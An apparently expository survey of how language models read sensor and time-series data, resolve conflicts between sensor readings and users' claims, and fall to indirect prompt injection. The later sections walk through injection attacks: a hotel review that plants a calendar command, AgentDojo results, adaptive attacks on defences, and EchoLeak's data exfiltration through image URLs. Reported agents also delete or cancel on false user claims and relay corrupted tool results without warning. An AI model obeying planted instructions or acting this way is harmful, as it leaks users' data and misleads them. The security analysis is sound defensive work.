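The clarity of a summary did not indicate how complete it was. Llama 3 8B received the highest clarity rating both when it mentioned a third of the abnormal events and when it mentioned none. One fluent summary described a patient's blood pressure as normal on a day when it reached 177 mmHg. Another gave a peak of 150 mmHg between 13:00 and 13:30, but the pressure peaked at 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was still high at 17:55. The main score would apparently count the second summary as a success because it mentioned high blood pressure.

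### Why the plots may have scored higher

Only the plot condition used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the other four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never received the numbers or statistics. The plots also showed the normal limits, so the model only had to detect where the line crossed them.

The prompts differed too. The prompt for raw numbers asked for trends and significant spikes but didn't give the normal ranges. The other two prompts listed the ranges and asked the model to label values "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low", and the plot prompt supplied the exact sentence to use. An event counted only if the summary named the vital sign and explicitly called it abnormal, so a summary of the raw numbers that reported a peak of 177 without calling it abnormal would not have counted. The plot prompt also covered one vital sign at a time, which makes each sign harder to overlook.

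The test probably contained few events. The scores for sustained events are all multiples of 20%, as they would be with only five such events. Four of the six nonzero scores for abnormal events match fractions with a denominator of 48. If there were about 48 abnormal events, the plots' lead over the best result with statistics is roughly four events.

The gain from raw numbers to statistics is more convincing because the same four models took both tests, though the change of prompt may explain part of it. But the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation discard the order of a day's readings, so they cannot show when a problem began or how long it lasted. Models that reported sustained events must have relied on something else in the input, or guessed.

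Even with flags for abnormal values, the best model using statistics left out nearly two thirds of the events. Much of the remaining problem may therefore be which events models include, rather than how well they read the data. Since a program had already found every event with simple rules, a monitoring system could have the program list the events and use the model only to explain them.

### Plots in place of long lists

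*Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, compared text with plots on the same models. Plots did better in 38 of 42 comparisons across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. Some of the largest gains came from motion recordings. In one task, the models had to tell falls from ordinary activity and from near falls, in which volunteers pretended to trip and then recovered. With the most examples in the prompt, plots raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

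But the text versions sometimes contained less data. Their examples could nearly fill a 128,000-token context, so the researchers had to discard some readings. In one activity-recognition test, the input for each question cost $0.32 as text and $0.032 as plots.

Plots didn't help with every task. On 30 days of exercise data, which fit easily in a table, one Gemini model did slightly better with plots and the other with text. GPT-4o did better with text at matching a curve to its derivative, at least without examples. A specialized classifier from 2017 beat every general model at detecting falls, catching 96% of falls and correctly rejecting 96% of other recordings, compared with 92% and 81% for GPT-4o with plots.

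Si and colleagues found similar gains on about 100 cases from companies' computer systems. The model read a rule in plain language, examined measurements such as network delay, and decided how to handle an alert. Each cell gives accuracy with text, then with a plot.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3% / 83.3% | 41.6% / 64.5% | 17.8% / 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6% / 79.4% | 42.5% / 62.5% | 17.3% / 48.7% |
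| GLM-4V-Plus | 38.9% / 66.7% | 30.8% / 70.0% | 0.0% / 49.3% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. Eight of the nine text scores are lower than that, which suggests the models often failed to give a valid answer. They tended to copy out large amounts of data, sometimes until they reached the output limit. Plots avoided that problem, but two plot scores in the third scenario are no better than guessing.

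Si and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to read plots, starting with basic features such as noise and repeating patterns. The trained model, KairosVL, scored 73.3% in the third scenario, up from 45.3% before training. It still sometimes gives a neighbouring time instead of the exact one. The researchers warn that models reading plots may not distinguish 150.1 from 150.01 on an axis from 100 to 200. Even on a plot 1,800 pixels high, those values would be less than two pixels apart.

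### Models that read the labels

In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from plots when models wrote short descriptions of data such as retail sales or air quality. In the main test, the models received the numbers, background information and a plot. Removing the plot usually changed the descriptions little and sometimes made the numbers in them more accurate. The models attended mainly to the plot's title and axis labels, not the curve.

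Printing the values on the plot made a much larger difference. Across five open models, it raised accuracy on the minimum by 9 to 26 points, and on the maximum by anywhere from almost nothing to 31 points. The models seem to have used the plot largely as another source of text.

This is compatible with the gains in the other two studies. The series in CaTS-Bench averaged only 27 values, and the models already had them as text. In the other studies, plots replaced lists of numbers that were often thousands of values long. A plot should help most when the text is too long to use well and the answer depends on the overall shape of the data. It adds little when the model needs a few exact values that are already in its context.

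A separate test suggests that some models can use a plot of a short series when they have nothing else. The models had to find the value at a given time in a series of just six values. Here are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Numbers only | Plot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.7% | 58.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.7% | 57.3% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 57.3% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
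| InternVL3 38B | 33.3% | 46.7% | 76.0% |

Plots alone beat numbers alone for seven of the eight models and tied with them for the eighth. Each score comes from only 75 questions, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The scores are low for such a simple task partly because Zhou and colleagues had removed questions that another model answered correctly. Receiving both formats helped InternVL3 38B a lot but hurt Gemini, so adding a redundant plot can lower a model's score.

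Using a program was far more reliable for exact statistics than reading the data in either format. QwenVL stated a series' mean correctly 49.6% of the time without a program and 98.5% when it could write and run one. For the maximum, the figures were 78.8% and 99.2%.

### Finding, counting and comparing events

In *TS-Skill*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models on 3,000 questions about artificial data. Some questions were about trends or brief spikes, some were about what happened at a particular time, and others required counting or comparing across several periods. Guessing scores about 0.25 on the scale used here.

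| Model and input | Trends and spikes | Particular times | Counts and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbers and plot | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, numbers and plot | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3, numbers | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| ChatTS 14B, trained encoder | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, analysis tools | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that plots are especially useful for finding a particular time, because the models given plots did better on those questions than on questions about trends. But DeepSeek-V3 showed an even larger gap between the two kinds of question without a plot. The comparison also varies both the model and the input, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

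GPT-5.4 did best on counts and comparisons, where its tools could select a period and calculate statistics. Its small lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance, and it disappeared on questions that combined several skills. On questions that involved both a particular time and a comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and Claude 0.75. A correct calculation helps only if the agent has chosen the right period.

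### Training an encoder on sensor data

Developers can train an encoder to turn readings directly into embeddings, without first converting them to text or a picture. SensorLM's encoder works much like those used for images. It cuts a day's record into patches and learns to match the day's embedding with that of a written description. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on 59.7 million hours of smartwatch data from more than 103,000 people.

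The researchers' software generated the descriptions automatically. Some gave statistics, others described patterns such as a rising heart rate, and others named activities such as an outdoor bike ride. To recognize an activity in a new record, the model compares the record's embedding with the embeddings of the possible activity names and picks the closest name.

SensorLM scored 0.84 at recognizing 20 activities, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the data as tables, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.51 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.50. SensorLM still made many errors, and its accuracy, with each activity weighted equally, was 31%, compared with 5% for guessing.

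The comparison favours SensorLM because it was trained on sensor descriptions that included activity names, while the general models had no comparable training on sensor records. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the general models with plots. The gap therefore reflects specialized training more than a weakness of any one format.

The choice of descriptions strongly affected what the encoder learned. SensorLM scored 0.51 when trained only on statistics, 0.71 with activities, and 0.84 with activities and patterns. Adding statistics to that combination lowered the score to 0.66, probably because a daily average reveals little about a half-hour run. Statistics did slightly improve predictions of anxiety from the embeddings.

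An encoder trained on one kind of question may not help with others. ChatTS, which also has an encoder for numerical data, scored close to chance on counts and comparisons in the TS-Skill test.

### Choosing how to process the signal

*SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a small specialized network to recognize activities and a language model only to choose how to process the signal. The network can fail when someone wears the sensor in a new place on the body. Moving it from the wrist to the ankle, for example, changes the direction of its axes, so the same activity produces different readings.

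One way to correct for this is to estimate the direction of gravity, u, from the acceleration readings. The software then splits each acceleration a into a vertical and a horizontal part:

vertical part = a · u

horizontal part = ‖a − (a · u)u‖

These values depend much less on how the sensor is turned. But the correction can make results worse when the estimate of gravity is unreliable or the original readings already work well.

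SenseAgent's software measures properties such as the network's confidence and the consistency of the gravity estimate, then puts them in a short report. The language model reads the report and proposes one of three fixed processing routes, but doesn't write or run code. A separate program checks the proposal and can replace the gravity route with a more cautious one.

The system helped most when both the wearer and the sensor's position were new. Under those conditions, it raised the average F1 score from 0.191 to 0.409 on one dataset and from 0.439 to 0.552 on another. It made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

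Averaged over all four datasets, SenseAgent gained 0.027 over the unaided network, compared with 0.003 when fixed rules replaced the language model. The model's choices may therefore help, but the published override rates suggest that a rule that always proposed the gravity route and left the decision to the checking program might do about as well. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing such a rule. The model proposed the gravity route in roughly 71% to 95% of runs, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, the checking program rejected that proposal in 93.7% of all runs, and without the check the score fell from 0.772 to 0.576. Replacing the 9-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.4 barely changed the results.

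The report keeps the language model's input to about 2,870 tokens per decision. A single window of sensor data, with 120 readings on each of six channels, would take roughly 3,600 to 5,800 tokens as text. A new decision took about 10.5 seconds, while the specialized network classified each window in 8 to 15 milliseconds.

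## Sensor numbers that contradict a user's statement

Sometimes an agent receives sensor readings that contradict what the user says. For example, a watch might record walking while its wearer tells a health assistant that they are sitting at a desk. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested four open models on such conflicts and found that, when given raw motion data, they almost always followed the user. The models probably couldn't read the motion data, which would explain the result better than the misplaced trust that the paper's title suggests.

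### 252 constructed conflicts

The test has 252 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The sensor data support one option, which counts as correct, and the user claims another. The 144 questions about physical activity use 14 motion features, such as `tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801`, the average acceleration along one axis. Another 48 questions use smart-home event logs with entries such as `M015_Kitchen ON`. The last 60 use labelled health readings, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beside the person's usual 65.

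The researchers generated all the readings, using published statistics for the motion data and clinical reference ranges for the health data, and wrote the users' claims from templates. (The paper's abstract mentions 576 conflicts, but that number appears to count the 144 activity questions once for each model.)

Each model answered every question with no evidence, with the sensor data only, with the user's claim only, and with both. The first letter it gave counted as its answer, so it could not write out any reasoning first. The table shows how often each model, when given both the sensor data and the user's claim, chose the sensor's option, the user's option or neither.

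| Model | Motion features | Home event logs | Health readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% / 100.0% / 0.0% | 10.4% / 89.6% / 0.0% | 55.0% / 15.0% / 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% / 90.3% / 8.3% | 10.4% / 83.3% / 6.2% | 5.0% / 11.7% / 83.3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.0% / 100.0% / 0.0% | 8.3% / 91.7% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.0% / 75.0% |
| Qwen3 35B | 0.0% / 99.3% / 0.7% | 37.5% / 62.5% / 0.0% | 51.7% / 10.0% / 38.3% |

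The motion column combines two sets of questions, and no model's answers matched the sensor more than 1.6% of the time in either set. The largest model did no better than the smallest on motion data, but it did better on event logs.

In the health results, 57% of the answers matched neither the sensor nor the user, even though the results look like a recovery. Llama and GLM mostly stopped following the user without starting to follow the sensor. A preference for a particular answer letter could produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't shuffle the options to check.

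### The Context Integration Ratio

Zhang and colleagues propose that motion data do change a model's internal state, but mostly in ways that can't affect its answer. They measure this with the Context Integration Ratio (CIR), which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Just before the model answers, its last layer holds a state h, a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers depending on the model. Record the state with the question alone and again with the sensor data or the user's claim added. The difference between the two states, δ, is the effect of that context.
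2. The model rescales its state to a standard length before scoring the answers, so only the direction of the state matters. Remove the part of δ that merely lengthens or shortens the original state, and call the rest δ⊥.
3. Each answer letter has its own direction, and its score depends on how far the state points that way. Four letters have at most four independent directions. Keep only the part of δ⊥ that lies within them, and call it δᵣ.
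4. Divide the two lengths:

CIR = ‖δᵣ‖ / ‖δ⊥‖

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect bears on the four scores, and 0 means none of it does. A change in a random direction would have a ratio of about √(4 / (d − 1)), where d is the number of entries in the state. For d = 4,096 this is 0.031, the only baseline the paper gives. The other baselines below come from the same formula.

| Model | Random baseline | Motion: sensor | Motion: user | Health: sensor | Health: user |
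|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 35B | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.112 | 0.047 |

The motion values are for the larger set of 80 questions. In every model, the user's claim had a higher ratio than the motion data. But only Llama's sensor ratio is as low as a random change would give. The other three models' sensor ratios are 1.4 to 2.3 times their baselines, so some of the sensor's effect reached the answer scores.

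The ratio also doesn't show whether the context pushes the model toward the right answer or a wrong one, and it counts changes that raise all four scores equally, which don't affect the choice. On the home event logs, the 35B model had a higher ratio for the sensor (0.123) than for the user (0.104), yet it followed the user in 62.5% of conflicts.

### Changing the answer from inside the model

To test the mechanism, the researchers took 802 wrong answers and pushed the model's final state in the direction that favours the correct letter over the user's letter. This corrected 80.2% of them. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected none.

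The push's success follows almost directly from how the model computes its scores. It shows that the researchers had found the right direction, but they needed the correct answer to find it. The push supplied the information that the model should have obtained from the sensor, so its success doesn't show that the model had read any of the sensor data.

In another intervention, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the user's influence that affects the answer scores. If a model had read the sensor data correctly and then overruled them, this removal should have revealed the sensor's answer. Accuracy on the motion questions rose only to between 4.7% and 30.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the models fell back on whatever they would have answered without evidence.

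### Accuracy with the sensor alone

Researchers should establish that a model can read a sensor before testing whether it discounts the sensor's readings. The paper reports sensor-only accuracy for two models, 28.6% and 40.5%, but only across all 252 questions, not for the motion questions separately. The lower figure is 72 correct answers, and guessing would produce about 63, give or take 7. Both figures include the labelled health readings, which are presumably easier, so accuracy on the motion features may have been no better than chance.

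A newer model also reads such data poorly. Konak (2026), in *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 summary features from five-second phone recordings of six activities, without any claim from a user. With 32 features, Claude identified 29.3% of 300 recordings correctly, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. A conventional classifier trained on other people's recordings got 89.0% from the same 32 features, so they contained enough information to identify most of the activities, but Claude made little use of it. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, answered "walking" for all 300.

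The proposed repair, Geometric Authority Calibration, works in a few late layers of the network, blending the model's state from the full prompt with its state from the question alone. It raised accuracy on the motion questions from between 0% and 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%. Random guessing on a set of 64 or 80 questions would score 25%, give or take about 5 points, so the repaired models did no better than guessing.

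That outcome is unsurprising, because the blend seems to consist mostly of the state from the bare question, so it discards most of the sensor reading's effect along with that of the user's claim. When there was no user claim to suppress, the method lowered the two models' overall accuracy from 28.6% and 40.5% to between 23.0% and 29.0%.

### Format, subject and translation

The motion and health questions differ in subject and in the kind of claim the user makes, as well as in format. In three of the four models, the user's CIR on health questions was less than half its value on motion questions, even though the claims were ordinary sentences in both. GLM's ratio for the sensor hardly changed. Weaker claims may therefore explain part of the improvement on health questions.

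Rewriting the readings in words while keeping the task the same is a fairer test of format. The rewording raised Llama's accuracy from 4.0% to 15.5% across all questions, and from 1.3% to 15.0% on the larger motion set. Qwen3 4B stayed at 15.1% overall because small gains on motion data offset losses on event logs and health readings. Llama's improved score is still below chance, so many of its answers must still have followed the user's claim. Llama also gained 20 points on the health readings, which already had clear labels, so the new wording probably did more than make the numbers readable.

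A stronger version would replace the sensor data with an observer's report that the person is walking. The paper describes such a version among its methods, but the results section doesn't include the models' performance on it.

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, separated format from subject more cleanly. They generated series of 16 risk readings and paired each with a written summary of a different series that pointed to the opposite answer. Seven small open models had to predict whether the next value would be high or low. All seven did very well when given only the correct source, so they could read both formats.

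When the numbers and text conflicted, the Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned toward the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Models evidently don't disregard data just because it is numeric, even in the Qwen3 family, whose models followed the user in nearly every motion conflict. However, the text here was a neutral summary, not a person's account of their own activity.

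Order also mattered, because whichever source came later in the prompt usually had more influence. Zhang and colleagues list the user's claim after the sensor data in their combined prompt, which may have given the user an extra advantage.

### Flattery as a rival explanation

Models might also follow users to please them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy and usually attribute to training that rewards answers people like. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that sycophancy isn't the whole explanation, because the version tested is a base model without that training, and it still followed the user in 90% of motion conflicts. It could simply have been matching words, since a user who claims to be sitting names one of the four options and a list of accelerations doesn't.

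*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the flattery explanation on four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus and Sonnet. Each test added a claim supporting a wrong option to an exam question that the model had answered correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it was the user's own belief, and a lookup tool's result was among the strongest influences. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

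In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's claim had about the same effect either way, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval. But an unsupported claim from the user did influence the models more than the same claim from a friend or stranger.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to claims in their context generally, and that deference to users is one case of this. Reducing that deference can therefore also make a model less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half the suggestions in that comparison were correct.

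These experiments used claims in words, so they can't show how the same models would treat raw accelerations. They do suggest that a sensor's conclusion would influence the models if software stated it as an answer.

### Evidence that models read and then override

It is easier to show that a model defers to a claim when the model can clearly read the evidence against it. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) gave decision models images with false descriptions and, as a control that the motion study lacks, also asked about each false claim separately. The models rejected 86.5% of the claims when asked directly but still got 26.4% of the conflict tasks wrong. Failure to recognize a false claim can explain only about half of those errors. In the rest, the models seem to have followed text that they could have recognized as false.

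However, *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models often favoured images over text, and that their preference could change with the order of the evidence, the dataset and the model family.

A user who persists can also get a model to abandon a correct answer. In a task from *KC-Bench* (2026), a database listed one valid phone number and one marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first recognized that the second number had expired, then used it anyway after a simulated user kept insisting. The sensor conflicts involved only one claim and one answer, so they don't test the effect of repeated insistence.

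### Current models with readable records

Nobody seems to have given a frontier model of late 2026 raw motion data together with a user's claim that contradicts it. The closest evidence comes from agents with readable records. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), users ask for irreversible actions on the basis of false claims. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record contains `item_count: 1`.

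Among 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when a user correctly said the record was empty, the average agent still acted 28% of the time when that claim was false, compared with 67% when the user made no such claim. The false claim made agents more cautious, apparently because it gave them something to check against the record. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted on a false claim.

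The number in this record is as bare as an acceleration of 0.2801, but its field name makes its meaning obvious, and seeing the contradiction requires no calculation. Earlier agents were less careful when the claim concerned a different record from the one they were about to change. Eighteen reliable agents cancelled the visible flight reservation 65% of the time when a search showed one reservation and `total_matches: 2`. They cancelled it 78% of the time when the user also said there was only one reservation.

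The newest models looked up the second reservation every time and then refrained from acting. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Their caution depends on an observation that reveals the conflict, and raw motion features may not reveal it.

### When a user should outrank a sensor

The user is wrong in every conflict that Zhang and colleagues constructed, but a model answering a single question can't know that. Following the user may even be the best choice for a model that reads the sensor badly. Suppose, as an invented example with four equally likely activities, that a model identifies the activity from sensor data 30% of the time and that users describe their own activity correctly 80% of the time. If errors are independent and fall equally on the wrong options, the odds in favour of the user in a conflict are

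(0.80 × 0.233) / (0.067 × 0.30) ≈ 9 to 1

Here 0.233 is the chance that the model misreads the sensor in that particular way, and 0.067 is the chance that the user makes that particular mistake. If the model read the sensor correctly 95% of the time, the odds would be nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the sensor.

Whether to trust the sensor or the user depends as much on the question as on the sensor's accuracy. For pain, fatigue, mood or how hard a workout feels, the user's report is the best evidence available, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A heart-rate sensor is better than the user at detecting an irregular heartbeat. Sensors can drift or be badly calibrated, and even accurate readings can mislead. For example, if a user who reports sitting has lent the watch to a friend who is out walking, the watch's motion data and the user's report can both be correct.

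Always trusting instruments over users would cause a different failure. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a corrupted tool result, and sometimes mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted answer without a warning.

A sensor reading may not carry extra weight just because it appears in a tool response. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted false records in a lookup task for Claude Opus 5. The model adopted the false answer in 57 of 60 trials when it came from a tool result and in all 60 when it came from plain text announced in advance. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

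For activity recognition, a designer can give the agent a trained classifier's label instead of raw features, along with the classifier's accuracy and a rule for which source has priority on which question. The four frontier models in the sycophancy study followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Carletti and colleagues found that the small open models they tested responded less reliably to signs of corrupted or missing data than to timestamps, so with such a model it is safer to apply the priority rule in ordinary code.

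## Instructions and code that agents obey by mistake

Text in an observation can mislead an agent about facts, and it can also change what the agent tries to do. In an instruction injection, somebody plants a command in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. Most papers call this indirect prompt injection. It differs from data injection, in which the agent keeps to the user's task but trusts a forged record. Researchers have demonstrated instruction injection against deployed products. It succeeds less often against newer models and when data is marked more clearly, but attackers who adapt to a defence regain some of their earlier success.

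*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this problem. It pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can influence the model without any access to it. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running unknown code.

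The attacks differ in how the injected text reaches the model. An attacker can leave it on a page for a model to retrieve, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it into a chat. A short command can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The attacks could lead to stolen data, fraud, slanted summaries, and commands that spread from one email assistant to the next. When researchers tested Bing's chat sidebar, it followed instructions on the open page that the reader couldn't see.

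### From a hotel review to a calendar entry

Suppose a user asks an agent which hotel with free parking has the best rating. The agent can read web pages and edit the user's calendar. One guest has ended a review of the Dune hotel by asking any assistant that reads it to put a visit to the hotel on its user's calendar.

The agent opens the page, and its software copies the page's text into the context. The context now holds two requests in ordinary English, one from the user and one from a stranger. The model should treat the second as part of a review. If it follows the request instead, it writes a tool call such as this:

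```
add_event(title="Visit Dune", date="2026-12-12")
```

The software carries out the call after checking that it is well formed and that the user has given the agent permission to edit the calendar. The stranger only had permission to post reviews, but could change the calendar by using the agent's permissions. If the agent also had a payment tool, a review could trigger a bank transfer in the same way.

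### Present, noticed or obeyed

Gupta and Tembey distinguish between a model failing to notice an injection in an observation and noticing it but still acting on it. They cite a study of Qwen3 8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns in which a probe of the model's internal state had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk.

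Detectors that look inside a model can perform very differently on attacks that fail and attacks that succeed. Gupta and Tembey compared five of them on two open models, scoring each from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) on how well it told injected inputs from harmless ones. One detector, trained to recognize that an injection is present, scored 0.898 on attacks that failed against a Qwen model but only 0.637 on attacks that succeeded. Another, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the successful ones. A single overall score would hide that the first detector does worse on the attacks that do harm.

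To explain why some injections succeed, they also cite Ye and colleagues, who measured how closely the network's internal representation of injected text resembled its representation of a user's message. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the resemblance was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. The software had labelled the text as coming from a tool, but the model seems to have inferred the source partly from how the text was written.

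*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* includes examples of all three outcomes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked through a fake policy notice in one set of restaurant reviews, but on a related task it identified a friendlier injection as suspicious and warned the user. GPT-5 scrolled past the same policy notice without mentioning it. In two runs under identical conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed an injection the first time and dismissed it as a distraction the second. A single test of an injection is therefore weak evidence of how often it works.

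### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become a standard test of these attacks. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment has its own attacker goals, 27 across the four, such as sending money to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

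The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. The agent receives it in a tool response, which the software formats as YAML by default. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

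Their main attack posed as an urgent note from the user. These were the results for seven of the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
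| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Debenedetti and colleagues observed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. This probably explains Command R+'s low attack success rate. But capability alone doesn't determine how readily a model obeys an attacker. Claude 3 Opus was about as capable as GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded a quarter as often.

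Small details of the injected text had large effects on how often attacks succeeded. Of four phrasings tested against GPT-4o, three succeeded only 4% to 6% of the time, while choosing the best of the four for each case succeeded about 58% of the time. An attack that got the user's or the model's name wrong succeeded about half as often as one that used no names. Injections near the end of a tool response worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time. This resembles the finding that models retrieve facts more reliably from the end of a long JSON response.

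The benchmark has kept growing. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations of task and attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves a goal that code can check, so it misses subtler influence. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a seller add instructions to its own product's description without changing any facts about the product. GPT-5, acting as a personal assistant, read the description and made a recommendation to a simulated user. Compared with neutral text, the instructions raised the share of users who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three environments. The assistant made no forbidden tool call,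 and it used information the seller never saw to give users personal reasons for choosing the product. Real users may be harder to sway.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences on AgentDojo, singly and in combination, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then wrote new attacks, knowing exactly which defences were in place.

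| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Success, fixed attacks | Success, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | – |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four defences combined | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The second row combines markers around outside text with a filter that limits the agent to the tools its task requires. Fixed attacks succeeded in one of 240 runs (0.4%). When the attackers adapted, the success rate rose to 8.0%.

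The four-defence combination looks perfect against fixed attacks, but it also stopped the agent from completing nearly all ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of its 38 failures without an attack to interactions between the defences. One defence reworded or deleted text that another defence, or the task itself, needed unchanged. Markers could also corrupt a file's identifier. A defence that rewrites observations changes their format, and so risks losing exact values that an agent depends on.

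The 13.3% for an undefended agent isn't directly comparable with the 47.7% for GPT-4o, because the first figure averages six families of attack and comes from a smaller sample of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so its rate is a poor estimate for the strongest models of late 2026.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that information by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) describes the flaw on the company's behalf in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

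The email contained instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the software retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all in one context. The instructions led Copilot to write sensitive details from that context into the web address of an image. When the chat window automatically tried to load the image, the request sent those details to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

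Copilot had no tool for sending data out, but it wrote text in Markdown's image format, which made the chat window send a network request. An agent's output format can therefore give it an ability that nobody intended.

Microsoft's software screened incoming text for injections, but Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, because instructions to an assistant can look just like instructions to an employee. Willison (2025) describes the general danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops private data from leaking this way, even if the model still obeys the email.

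*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, but it was researchers who demonstrated it, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

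### Commands hidden in a code repository

Google released Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that asking the agent to describe an unfamiliar project could lead it to run an attacker's commands.

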